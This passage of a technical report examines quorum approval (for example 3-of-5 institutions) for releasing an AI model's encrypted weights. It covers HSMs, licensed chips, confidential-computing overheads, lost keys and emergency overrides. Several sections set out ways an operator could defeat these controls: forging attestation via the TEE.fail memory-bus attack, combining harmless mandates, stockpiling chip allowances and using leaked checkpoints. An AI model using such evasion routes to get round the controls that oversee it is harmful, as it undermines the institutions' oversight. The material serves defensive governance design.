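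An operator could also split a harmful project into pieces that look harmless. The court, the committee and the audit office might approve a mandate for extracting names from letters, while the company, the ministry and the audit office approved another for rating how angry a text sounds. By using both on the same letters, the operator could produce a list of angry citizens. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar way around limits on model size, in which a developer builds a large system from several smaller ones. All five approvers should see every mandate in force, including those they didn't sign, so that they can notice such combinations.

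Mandates also share a weakness with design C because software has to enforce them. A bug in the inference program could let an attacker take over the virtual machine and ignore the mandate, while the HSM's log showed only properly approved releases. Mandates should therefore be checked by a small program isolated from the much larger one that runs the model. Moving the check to a separate chip could isolate it further.

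### Chips that stop without a licence

A chip could refuse to compute without a current licence, whatever software it was running. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing. They divide it into a licence that permits a set amount of computation, a meter that tracks how much has been done, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the limit is reached. One commercial example they cite is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some features of their processors. It protects Intel's revenue, so a customer bypassing it would not cause a catastrophe.

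The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which would place thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each AI chip. Each block controls something the chip can't work without, such as part of its addition logic or a switch that routes data. The block has its own allowance, which works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero and the block stops its part of the chip from working.
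2. The block generates a random nonce, which the chip's owner sends to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit, and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working again.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use roughly 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The design uses so many blocks because an attacker would then have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. In the main design, the chip also holds no secret that an attacker could extract, since checking a signature requires only the public key.

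Restarting the server doesn't help the operator here, because every block resets to zero. Petrie recommends that several independent parties jointly hold the signing key, so that no single thief can issue licences, and that licences last for days in case the network fails.

A 3-of-5 rule could therefore control the licences, but approving each one separately would be awkward. Every block needs its own licence, so the eight GPUs, with 1,000 blocks each, would need 8,000 signatures per renewal. The approvers would have to authorise a whole batch for a signing service to sign. Their approval would need to cover the exact list of nonces, or whoever ran the service could add other chips to the batch.

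The bigger problem in the example is that the licence covers the chip, so three approvers who license the eight GPUs for sorting invoices also license them to run anything else. Petrie leaves licences for particular weights or tasks to future work. The allowance also falls only when the chip computes, so as described, an operator could save it for later by leaving the chip switched on but idle.

The design is also meant for a different attacker. It is mainly intended to stop someone from unlocking more than 10,000 chips without permission, for instance in a secret billion-dollar project. An attack that takes a week of laboratory work per chip would be impractical at that scale, but the operator in the example has to unlock only eight chips.

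Unlike any scheme based on encrypted weights, chip licences could still work after the weights had leaked, because an operator with a readable copy doesn't need the HSM but does need GPUs that will run. But this would help only if nearly every suitable GPU required a licence. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, while running the 400 GB model takes only eight. Petrie and colleagues accept that motivated actors will always find some computing power outside such a system. Today's GPUs, including the B200, have no security blocks, and they would remain usable for years after new chips arrived.

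### Rules set by a quorum of states

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which would put a second chip, the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything else. Both would sit inside an enclosure that wipes their secrets if someone tries to open it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) favours connecting the guarantee processor directly to the AI chip's data path. An attacker who hacked the inference program would then still have to get past a separate chip.

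The guarantee processor can enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, and changing the rules would require the signatures of whoever set them. The devices could also require a time-limited operating licence, signed by all or a majority of a group of governments, for general use or for one particular training run. A licence from any one government in the group could be enough (a 1-of-N rule), but then the operator would need only one friendly government.

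FlexHEG could also restrict a model to particular devices with particular safeguards, which is the closest FlexHEG comes to enforcing a mandate. The weights would leave a device only in encrypted form, and only approved devices could decrypt them. The guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless the processor received an update every three months, for example, so old rules would not stay in force for long.

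Such a system gives whoever signs the licences great power over everyone who owns a chip. As a safeguard, Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline, a set of computations that no authority can switch off. It might include specific models that the authorities had signed as safe, or anything done on a group of chips too small to be dangerous. Users can't be forced to install a new version of the baseline, so mistakes in it are hard to correct, such as including a model that may later turn out to be unsafe. The exemption for small groups of chips could also let the example model run without approval, since a single server with eight GPUs is enough to run it.

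Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible. But they expect that strong physical security and good verification methods will take several years to develop, and that early versions will compromise on both security and rules.

### How close approval by several parties is

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty proposed mechanisms in April 2026 on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Where sources disagreed, the paper used the more cautious rating. Those closest to the example are:

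| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Remote attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attesting AI workloads well enough for regulation or treaties | Requires research and development |
| Chips that stop without a licence | Requires research and development |
| FlexHEG's verifiable claims | Requires research and development |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

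The last of these covers three similar proposals. Sastry and colleagues described training that starts only when every required party has signed cryptographically, and Belfield proposed the same condition for large training runs. The third is FlexHEG's licence from a group of governments. According to Ansari, no prototype exists. Nobody has settled how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, what happens when one doesn't answer, or how much delay the signatures would add. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want a way to pause dangerous training worldwide. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), they also concede that some of their proposed mechanisms are not ready to deploy, especially those that change the hardware.

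The rating applies to training, which is harder to control than running a finished model. A new training run starts from random numbers, so there are no encrypted weights to withhold. The approvers would have to control the chips themselves, and a large run uses thousands. To run the 400 GB model, the operator needs a 32-byte key, which an HSM can withhold. A 3-of-5 rule also answers some of the open questions, since two approvers can fail to reply without blocking approval. The HSM's policy determines how the keys work, but not who should choose the approvers.

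Ansari's rating for attestation may also be too cautious for a single server. Citing a 2025 source, Ansari says the main obstacle is that confidential computing can't yet cover several GPUs, but NVIDIA now supports groups of eight. However, Ansari also found no comprehensive framework for governing computation once a model is in use, so a group of institutions that wanted to write mandates would have few examples to follow.

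### Whether any request should wait for the approvers

Chandra and colleagues argue against asking people for approval during use. "Nothing at inference time may depend on reaching the governance layer," they write, meaning the body that decides whether the agent may run. In their design, this body decides slowly, once per period, and signs a licence. The chip then checks each request against the licence by itself, without a network connection, and stops when the budget or the time runs out. The researchers prove results about the voting but don't build the hardware.

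The argument is strong for routine work. If every invoice needed a reply from three institutions, a failed network cable or an attack on the approvers' computers would stop the ministry's payments. Under a lease or mandate, the same failure matters only if it lasts until the lease or mandate expires.

Their way of deciding suits the example less well. Supporters and opponents contribute a special currency, and each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who give 4 units each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 has a strength of only 36, so many small contributors can outweigh one large one. The agent needs a larger margin to start than to continue, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off. A fixed group of approvers could do something similar by requiring four approvals to start and three to renew.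 If it required three to start and two to renew, two corrupt approvers would need only one honest approval to start the model and could then keep it running indefinitely.

Chandra and colleagues also limit their scheme to agents whose effects are reversible, and call military uses and other irreversible actions a poor fit. The scheme therefore doesn't cover the use that most worries the approvers in the example, helping a small group to seize power. For such uses, the software could hold any request that no mandate covers until three approvers had signed it, while everyone else's work continued. An army that expected to need answers within seconds would not accept the wait, and would ask for a broad mandate in advance. If the approvers granted it, the army could use the model almost as freely as if they had approved only the loading of the model.

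## What does the gate cost in speed, delay and availability?

Confidential mode slows the GPUs on every request. The HSM and the five approvers are not involved in ordinary requests, but they can delay the model each time it starts, or prevent it from starting if too many approvers are away or have lost their keys.

### Confidential mode on eight B200s

The test closest to the example server is in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Asad and Grunseid ran every test twice on one Intel server with eight B200s, using the same disks and GPUs, once with confidential mode and Intel's TDX protection on and once with both off. They also restarted the server between runs. An early run without a restart had shown a 16% loss on a task whose real loss was 2%, because an earlier program had left a GPU in a bad state.

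In confidential mode, the server produced about 1–3% fewer tokens per second with well-configured inference software, and 30–40% fewer with the software's default settings. Training on eight GPUs took 10–13% longer, or 24% longer in a number format that saves memory. Confidential mode reserved 700 MB of each GPU's 183 GB of memory and didn't increase electricity use.

A service that needs 100 ordinary servers would have to pay for about 103 at a 3% loss and about 154 at a 35% loss.

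Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that benefits if the overhead looks low, but they publish unfavorable results as well as favorable ones, with the settings for each. They didn't measure how long a confidential virtual machine takes to start or to complete attestation, a delay the example server would face at every approved start.

### Why commands to the GPU cost more

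A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the GPU runs perhaps 180 small programs, and the CPU normally sends a separate command to start each one. In confidential mode, those commands travel over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per command in this mode and 3.45 without it, a difference of about 12 microseconds. When all eight GPUs belonged to one confidential group, the difference was about 31 microseconds.

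In a test program that sends 181 commands, a whole step took 2,644 microseconds normally and 6,358 in confidential mode, which is 2.41 times as long. The CPU can instead record the whole step in advance as a single list, called a CUDA graph, which the GPU can run after one command. With the graph, the step took 2,500 microseconds normally and 2,589 in confidential mode, or 1.04 times as long. The GPU did the same arithmetic in both versions, but the graph removed nearly all the commands and the extra time that came with each.

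At 12 microseconds each, 181 commands would account for only about 2,200 of the roughly 3,700 microseconds that confidential mode added. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 microseconds as a minimum.

Real inference software rarely fits a whole step into one graph. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, splits the graph at every layer of the model and still sends about 185 commands per step. With eight requests at a time, each step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, so the GPU produced a third fewer tokens. The extra 2.28 milliseconds stay roughly the same however many requests share the step, so Asad and Grunseid project a smaller loss of output, about 15%, at the larger batches a busy service would use.

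SGLang, another such program, lost 34–39% for a different reason. Normally the GPU starts the next step while the CPU is still copying out the previous token. In confidential mode the copy has to finish first, so the GPU waits. With 64 requests in progress, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Moving the copying to a separate thread, together with full graphs, cut the loss on one GPU to under 1%. As of June 2026, the standard versions of the serving programs did not include this change.

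A quorum makes such fixes slower to adopt, because the five institutions have to review and rebuild the approved image after every patch. An operator losing a third of the server's output has a good reason to press for quick approval, and an operator who wanted to slip something into the image could give the same reason.

Finding the cause of a slowdown is also harder. Confidential mode disables NVIDIA's tools for timing work on the GPU because they could leak protected data. To time single commands, Asad and Grunseid had to turn on the GPU's debug mode. A verifier guarding real weights should reject a GPU in that mode, so the operator would have to do that kind of tuning on a server without the protected model.

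### Why traffic between GPUs costs more

GPUs that share a model combine their results over NVLink. Encryption lowered the speed of these transfers by 10–18% in the tests, and a short message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Software can reduce the traffic but can't remove the overhead of encrypting it.

The GPUs exchange much more data while processing the user's prompt than while generating the answer, so confidential mode slows requests with short answers the most. With 1,024-token prompts and 32 requests at a time, it reduced speed by 14.4% when answers were 256 tokens long and by 1.1% when they were 2,048. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, and when Asad and Grunseid repeated the 2,048-token test, the loss was about 3%.

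The invoice-sorting model would be at the high end of the slowdown range, since it reads a whole invoice and answers with one category code. But 200,000 invoices a month is one every 13 seconds, so the server would be idle most of the time anyway. An assistant that writes long replies to thousands of staff would need far more of the server's capacity but would lose a smaller share of it.

Spreading the model over fewer GPUs also helps. On four GPUs, the same test lost 1.5% and produced 94% as many tokens as on eight. The example server could load two copies of its model, each spread over four GPUs. That would put 100 GB of weights on each GPU and leave about 80 GB for conversations. The gain depends on the model. The tested model uses only 6 billion of its 229 billion weights for each token, so four GPUs were nearly as fast as eight.

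### Why other studies report different losses

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented one H100 from Google and tested two smaller models. With confidential mode on, the first token took 21.8% and 27.8% longer to arrive. The paper reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as a share of throughput with confidential mode on. As a share of throughput with confidential mode off, the baseline Asad and Grunseid use, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

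Those averages don't show how much the delay grows near full load. With 32 requests in progress, the larger model had reached its limit in confidential mode but not in ordinary mode, and the typical wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds instead of 2.9. The paper recommends reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point, which seems sensible for an operator who can't predict demand.

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, compared protected GPUs with protected CPUs. On an H100 rented from Microsoft, confidential mode reduced throughput by 4–8%, and the loss shrank as batches and prompts grew. Protected CPUs lost under 10% of their throughput, and each token took up to 20% longer. Intel, which makes those CPUs, provided hardware and other support for the study. For a small model with few requests, renting a protected CPU could be cheaper than renting a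 protected GPU. Protected CPUs aren't a realistic choice for the example, because a model with 70 billion weights generated text too slowly for comfortable reading on two CPUs, and the example model is several times larger.

| Study | Hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Up to eight B200s | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, software as shipped | One B200 | 34–39% |
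| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 4–8% |

Software probably accounts for much of the spread, as it did with SGLang. Wang and colleagues didn't record what the GPU was doing during their tests, so the cause of the losses they measured is unknown.

A fixed delay also matters less when each step involves more computing. This may explain why the larger model in the H100 test lost more than the smaller one. It has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, while the smaller model uses all 7 billion.

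A single H100 also sends no data to other GPUs, so neither H100 study is enough to predict how much confidential computing would slow the 400 GB model on eight GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues expected Blackwell's additional encryption to make it slower than the H100. The B200 tests partly confirmed this, because the encrypted links caused some slowdown, but the GPUs' own calculations ran at almost full speed.

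*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the first widely cited benchmark, found a loss below 7% for most queries and almost none for larger models. It attributed the loss to data transfer between CPU and GPU. The newer tests suggest that the number of commands and the time spent waiting for copies matter more than the volume of data, at least once the weights are on the GPU.

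All these losses are small compared with the slowdown from computing directly on encrypted data, which Chrapek and colleagues put at up to 10,000 times. That method would remove the need to trust the chip's protection.

### Waiting for three people

Waiting for approvers will usually account for most of the delay, because loading the weights takes seconds even at 3.5 GB per second for each GPU, the lowest encrypted speed in the B200 study. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the server can start when the third approval arrives. If the five approvers would answer after 10 minutes, 25 minutes, one hour, four hours and a day, the server would wait an hour under this rule, or a day if all five had to approve.

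If an approver's signature fails the check, Securosys' HSM rejects any other approvals from that person for five minutes. It can still use the key if enough other approvers sign. The delay hardly matters for a planned start, but a fault in the approvers' shared app could block all of them at once.

A program can also act as an approver and answer immediately. Securosys suggests combining such a program with human reviewers, or running its rules inside the HSM, where the operator can't easily change them. Requiring the program's signature in addition to three human ones is safer than giving it one of the five places. If it held one of those places and signed whatever passed its tests, the operator would need only two of the four remaining people.

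### Choosing M and N

Suppose each approver is reachable on a given day with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five are reachable is the sum of three cases:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.0729
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.3281
- All five: 0.9⁵ = 0.5905

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which approvers are reachable. The total shows that a 3-of-5 rule succeeds 99.1% of the time. A 5-of-5 rule succeeds only when all five approvers are reachable, which happens 59.0% of the time. If a lease must be approved each day, on the day itself, the 3-of-5 rule would miss about one day in 117 and the 5-of-5 rule about 12 days a month.

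The same sum gives the risk of corruption. If the operator has a 5% chance of corrupting each approver, again independently, the chance of corrupting at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. Other rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Enough approvers reachable | Enough approvers corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2-of-5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
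| 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5-of-5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 0.73% |
| 4-of-7 | 99.7% | 0.02% |

A 4-of-7 rule is better than 3-of-5 in both columns, as long as the owner can find seven institutions as independent as the original five, which would be difficult in most countries.

The 0.12% figure is correct only if approvers are compromised independently of one another. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of some event that gives the operator all five approvers at once, such as a flaw in the phone app they all use or an order from a superior they share. The risk rises to about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. Raising M hardly helps, because the same event would defeat a 5-of-5 rule too. An owner with money to spend on security would therefore gain more by giving the approvers different devices and software than by requiring four approvals instead of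 three.

Approvers in one country take the same public holidays and use the same phone networks, so several can be unreachable at once. The true chance of reaching three of them on a particular day may therefore be well below 99.1%.

Approvers who are reachable may also refuse. If two approvers refuse every request, the model can start only when the other three are all reachable and willing. With the same 0.9 probability, all three would be reachable 72.9% of the time.

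Starting the model also requires working equipment. If the example's single HSM is available 99% of the time, the chance of a successful start falls from 99.1% to about 98.2%, a bigger loss than absent approvers cause on their own. A second HSM solves this, but it needs a copy of the wrapping key with the same rules attached.

### When an approver loses a key

The loss of an approver's key may be permanent, unlike an approver's absence. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the professional society of cryptographers, cancelled its own election because one of the three trustees had irretrievably lost their private key (IACR, 2025). Each trustee held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and all three had to take part, so nobody could read the result even though the other two had done their share of the decryption. The association ran the election again from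 21 November to 20 December.

The 3-of-3 rule kept any two trustees from secretly decrypting votes together. IACR replaced it with a 2-of-3 rule and a written procedure for the trustees. Two dishonest trustees can now read the votes, but lost keys are less likely to prevent decryption. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails 5.9% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule about 0.12%.

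If the only copy of a model's weights is encrypted and too many approvers lose their keys, the weights can't be recovered, and training the model again may be expensive. The owner can avoid that risk by keeping an unencrypted copy in a safe, but then anyone who can open the safe can use the weights without the quorum's approval.

In design A, the HSM requires three approvals to use the wrapping key and four to change the list of approvers. If one approver loses their signing key, the other four can register a replacement. If a second approver loses theirs before that happens, the remaining three can still start the model, but they can no longer change the list. One more loss makes the wrapping key permanently unusable. The approvers should therefore replace a lost key immediately, even though the model can still run without it. They should also test every key on a schedule, because an approver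 who rarely signs may not notice that their key is missing.

Design B has no such deadlock, because any three approvers who still have their shares can make a new share for a colleague. If only two shares survive, the data key is lost. Design C tolerates the most key loss of the three, because the broker still holds the data key however many approvers lose their own keys. The institutions can then recover by approving a new image with new public keys.

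If every approver registers a second key as a spare, two corrupt approvers can produce four valid signatures and pass a rule that requires three, because the HSM counts keys, not people. A spare should instead be a copy of the approver's original private key, stored in a safe at the approver's own institution.

### Emergency overrides

The owner may want a way to start the model when the approvers can't be reached. The simplest is an emergency key held by one trusted person, but that person could then bypass the quorum, as could an on-call engineer with the right to unlock the wrapping key. If each person has a 5% chance of being corrupted, the emergency key raises the total risk of an unauthorized start from 0.12% to 5.1%, a factor of about 44. Adding more approvers or raising M would barely change the 5.1%.

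Splitting the emergency key among three people, any two of whom can use it, reduces the total risk to about 0.84%. That is still seven times the risk without an override, because an operator who fails to get approval from the main approvers can try the emergency group.

An automatic rule that lowers the threshold from three to two if nobody has answered for 24 hours would be a mistake in the example, because the operator can hold back the requests. The HSM can't distinguish an unreachable approver from one who never received the request, so an operator with two corrupt approvers would only need to wait a day.

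A declared emergency is also a likely pretext for seizing power, so an override that bypasses the quorum could be abused when the quorum mattered most. Where the model does routine work, it is better to prepare a substitute that needs no approval, such as a weaker model or a manual procedure for paying urgent invoices.

Each institution could also appoint a deputy who can sign when the main approver is away. If each of the two is reachable with probability 0.9, the institution can answer 99% of the time. However, the operator could then corrupt either person, which raises the chance of corrupting an institution from 5% to 9.75%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance that the operator corrupts enough institutions would rise to 0.80%. With deputies, the owner can instead require four approvals. A 4-of-5 rule with deputies gets enough approvals 99.9% of the time, and the operator's chance of corrupting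 enough institutions is about 0.04%, so it is both more available and safer than 3-of-5 without deputies. The calculation again assumes that everyone is independent, but a deputy who shares an office with the main approver may well be away on the same day.

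## What happens if the operator attacks the hardware itself?

All three designs for tying the approvals to the key depend on the operator being unable to forge an attestation report or read the memory of a confidential virtual machine. Intel and AMD claim these protections only if nobody physically tampers with the server, and the operator in the example can open the case.

### Whom the chip makers had in mind

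A hospital that rents a confidential server from a cloud company mainly worries about hackers and curious administrators. It trusts the company to keep the building secure, since the company would lose customers if it let strangers in. A quorum rule can't rely on that trust, because the people with physical access to the servers are the ones it is meant to restrain.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues found the same mismatch in several blockchain services (*TEE.fail*). Users rely on the chip so that they don't have to trust the machine's owner, but the chip makers rely on the owner to keep attackers away from the hardware.

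NVIDIA plans for some physical attacks. According to Gu and colleagues, its threat model (the list of attacks a design should withstand) includes tapping the connection between CPU and GPU and pulling a GPU out of the server. But NVIDIA's design also relies on Intel's and AMD's CPU protection, so an attacker who breaks that protection can undermine the GPU's as well. NVIDIA describes its confidential virtual machines as isolating the customer's work from "privileged host software", which doesn't cover an operator who physically tampers with the hardware.

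Research that builds on these chips can have the same limits. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for using attestation to prove facts about large models, does not cover attacks on the memory connection or the physical swapping of GPUs.

### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues disclosed their attack in October 2025 and presented a poster on it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its software, and the operator has both. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues bought theirs second-hand for under $1,000 and concluded that a hobbyist could do the same.

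On fully updated Intel servers that Intel listed as "UpToDate", they recovered the secret that certifies a chip's attestation reports. They could then sign a valid report for any machine, including one with no protection. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run two applications, including a chat interface for a language model, without protection while passing NVIDIA's check.

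Choosing AMD would not avoid the problem, because the researchers recovered signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 servers. Forging reports is a stronger result than reading a key, though, and in a summary quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the researchers claim to have extracted attestation keys only "in some cases".

Neither Intel nor AMD disputed the findings. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025) that the research doesn't change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD wrote the same day, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, that it plans no fixes because such attacks are out of scope. Both companies had responded the same way to two earlier physical attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel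 and AMD*. Those attacks worked only on servers with the older DDR4 memory, while the TEE.fail attack works on DDR5, which current servers use.

An operator could also exploit a smaller gap without opening the case. On NVIDIA's B300, software on the host manages the switches that connect the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can check the health of those connections but can't yet get attestation of that software or the routes it has set. Encryption between the GPUs should limit what an operator could learn by changing the routes.

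### What forged evidence does to a 3-of-5 rule

Suppose the operator in the example can forge Intel's evidence. They ask for approval to sort November's invoices and attach reports showing the approved image, eight genuine B200s and a public key. But the matching private key is on the operator's laptop.

In design A, this attack has the same effect as a corrupt verifier, even though the verifier is honest and the signatures it checks are valid. Three approvers sign a routine request, and the HSM encrypts the data key for the laptop. The operator can then run the model outside the approved software, where no lease or mandate applies. The operator can even use the stolen copy to sort the invoices, so that nobody notices anything missing.

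No approver has to be corrupt, so the 0.12% risk calculated for the 3-of-5 rule no longer applies. The operator only needs the approvers to grant one ordinary request. If they granted only one such request in ten, independently each time, 20 requests would give the operator an 88% chance of success. A 5-of-5 rule would hardly help, since all five approvers would probably grant a request to sort invoices. Several independent verifiers wouldn't help either, because they would all check the same forged signature and get the same answer.

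Design B fails in the same way, since three honest approvers send their shares to the laptop. Design C is worse because the operator needs no approvals.

In designs A and B, an operator who forges evidence still needs the approvers' signatures, and the approvers can refuse. The attack therefore works only while they believe that the machine is sound. They would sign nothing new for an operator who had openly seized the server room or whom they already distrusted.

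The operator might also attack the approved server itself. Chuang and colleagues showed that protecting the attestation secrets would not be enough, because they could take an application's own key directly from protected memory. They attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all share one master key, so breaking into one machine exposed the whole network. Similarly, if the company in the example used one data key on ten servers, breaking into any one of them would be enough to expose the weights.

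The researchers don't report recovering a model's weights or the key to an encrypted file, and either might be harder to get than the keys they did recover. Given the price of the equipment, an owner should still plan for the possibility. That is a reason to have the image erase the data key after loading the weights, even though reloading them after a crash would then need new approvals.

### How the HSM compares

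HSM makers assume a thief may get hold of the device, so a Level 3 HSM erases its unprotected keys when someone opens it. An ordinary server keeps working after someone opens its case, because its makers expect technicians to replace parts such as fans and memory modules. The server also constantly moves data between separate parts, whereas the wrapping key never has to leave the HSM's case.

The HSM can be kept outside the operator's building because it sends and receives only short messages. The institutions could keep it in the court's basement and a spare at the audit office. The GPU server is much harder to remove from the operator's control, since running it is the operator's job.

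The strongest attackers may be able to defeat a Level 3 device. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires at least Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between protected sites, and leaves open whether that is enough against the most capable states. In the example, though, an operator has little reason to attack the HSM, because it gives the data key to the server at every approved start and the server is easier to open.

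### What the SL5 standard says accelerators lack

The SL5 standard is named after the fifth and highest of RAND's security levels. The SL5 Task Force, a project of a US non-profit, published the first draft in March 2026 and describes it as preliminary. Systems that meet the standard are meant to withstand operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, a million times the budget of the TEE.fail attack.

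Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to stay secure even when an attacker controls the host, taps the connections or physically attacks the chip. The table compares the features they ask for with Blackwell's. The "Yes" entries are based on NVIDIA's descriptions, and the others are based on the draft.

| Feature | Does Blackwell have it? |
|---|---|
| An identity built into the chip, protected key storage and attestation | Yes |
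| Encryption between accelerators | Yes |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | No, it depends on the CPU's TEE |
| Checks that only authorised code runs | Only with help from the CPU's TEE |
| Tamper protection for the computing cores and memory | Physical attacks are outside commercial threat models |

A forged Intel report does so much damage because two of the entries depend on the CPU. If the accelerator controlled its own memory and checked its own code, the approvers could release the key on the accelerator's evidence alone, and breaking the CPU would gain the operator nothing. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require the CPU to be trustworthy.

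They also warn about composition attacks, in which an attacker runs individually authorised programs in a sequence that leaks data. Current accelerators have no defence against these. Ascend-CC's firmware checks both the tasks and their order. Alternatively, the owner could allow only a few large programs that specialists have already examined, which requires nothing from the chip maker but is more work for the owner.

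The draft calls for tamper protection close to that of an HSM. This protection has to cover every place where data is readable, including the computing cores, and the chip may respond to tampering by erasing its secrets.

Chip makers have to include such features before they finalise a design, and the draft tells buyers to ask for them years ahead. It lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time for the task force's target of 2028 or 2029. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the project, says that on the default path AI companies will probably automate their own research before they reach SL5.

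### What the institutions can do with today's chips

A **list of permitted machines** is probably the cheapest remedy. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to particular CPUs in places known to be secure. If the verifiers in the example accepted evidence only from the CPUs and GPUs of the approved server, a secret taken from another Intel server would be useless because evidence produced with it would identify the wrong chip, so the operator would have to attack the approved server itself.

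The institutions have to list the chips' identities before the operator is ever alone with the machine. Otherwise the operator could open the machine first and have its chips added to the list afterwards. Changing this list should take four approvals, like changing the list of approvers, so replacing a faulty processor would also take four.

**Proof of location** is evidence that a machine is in a particular data centre. Chuang and colleagues write that several blockchain services have adopted location checks or lists of machines since the disclosure. In the example, a location check would be useful if the server were rented from a cloud company with no reason to help the operator. The approvers would then rely on the cloud company's staff not to open the case. If the ministry both owned the data centre and ran the model, the check would only confirm that the server was in a building the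 operator could enter.

**Split custody** of the server room protects the approved server directly. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times in rooms that hold protected models. It also requires a continuous escort for anyone without the highest clearance, including a vendor's technician. In the example, the court and the audit office could each hold the key to one of two locks, so the operator's technicians could enter only with both keys.

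Keeping a guard from each institution in the room around the clock would take 168 hours a week per institution, or about eight full-time jobs in total. Sealing the room, fitting sensors and opening it only for repairs would be cheaper. A sensor could cut the server's power as soon as someone broke in, which would clear the data key and the weights from memory. A restart would then need three approvals, so users would have to wait after a false alarm, and the approvers would know to refuse after a real break-in.

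The draft lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager certify its own rooms, which makes sense when the company is defending itself against foreign spies. In the example, the operator could be certifying their own server room, so the approvers should inspect and certify it themselves. The draft also raises the question of whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

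The draft also caps how fast data can leave the protected rooms, using hardware that software can't override. At one kilobyte per second, which is enough for category codes, copying out 400 GB would take nearly 13 years, but copying out the 32-byte data key would take a fraction of a second. The cap therefore helps only if every copy of the encrypted weights also stays inside, and in the example the operator could have copied the file long ago.

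Better memory encryption in the CPU would be the lasting fix. Intel's earlier protection for PCs resisted this type of attack better, but it covered only 512 MB of memory, and the example's weights are nearly 800 times that size. Intel gave up some of that strength to protect up to 1 TB on servers. Chuang and colleagues say that combining the stronger protection with the larger capacity needs more research, and Intel has indicated that an update can't repair the chips it has already sold. A server bought today will therefore depend on its locks and lists for as long as it runs.

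## What stays open even if the hardware works as intended?

If nobody opens the server's case and every chip and HSM works as its maker promises, the operator in the example can't get the data key without three approvals. But they won't need the key if they can find a readable copy of the weights, or a comparable model, elsewhere. They could also try to change the approved software or the rules, pressure the approvers, or get an honest approval and then use the model for something else.

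### Copies outside the gate

A company normally has its model's weights in readable form throughout training. It also saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the unfinished weights, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Saving one every six hours during a 90-day run would produce 360 checkpoints, or 144 TB for the 400 GB model. The last few would be nearly as good as the finished model. Backup systems may copy the checkpoints, and researchers may make further copies to test or compress the model.

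If one of those files turns up on a disk the operator can reach, the operator no longer needs the approvers. The company can search its systems and delete what it finds, but it can't prove to the court or the audit office that it found everything. No one can recall a copy that has leaked. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

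Deleting every unencrypted copy of the weights would not remove copies of the data key. Someone who encrypted the weights on an ordinary computer could have written down the 32-byte key, which is only 64 hexadecimal characters. With the key and the encrypted file, the operator could decrypt the model without creating an entry in the HSM's log.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two remedies. The company can tighten security on its training servers and destroy the readable weights as soon as it has encrypted them, in which case the approvers have to trust its staff. Or it can train and encrypt the model inside a TEE, so that even the company never has a readable copy. They leave the design of such a system out of their paper. In the example, it might work like this:

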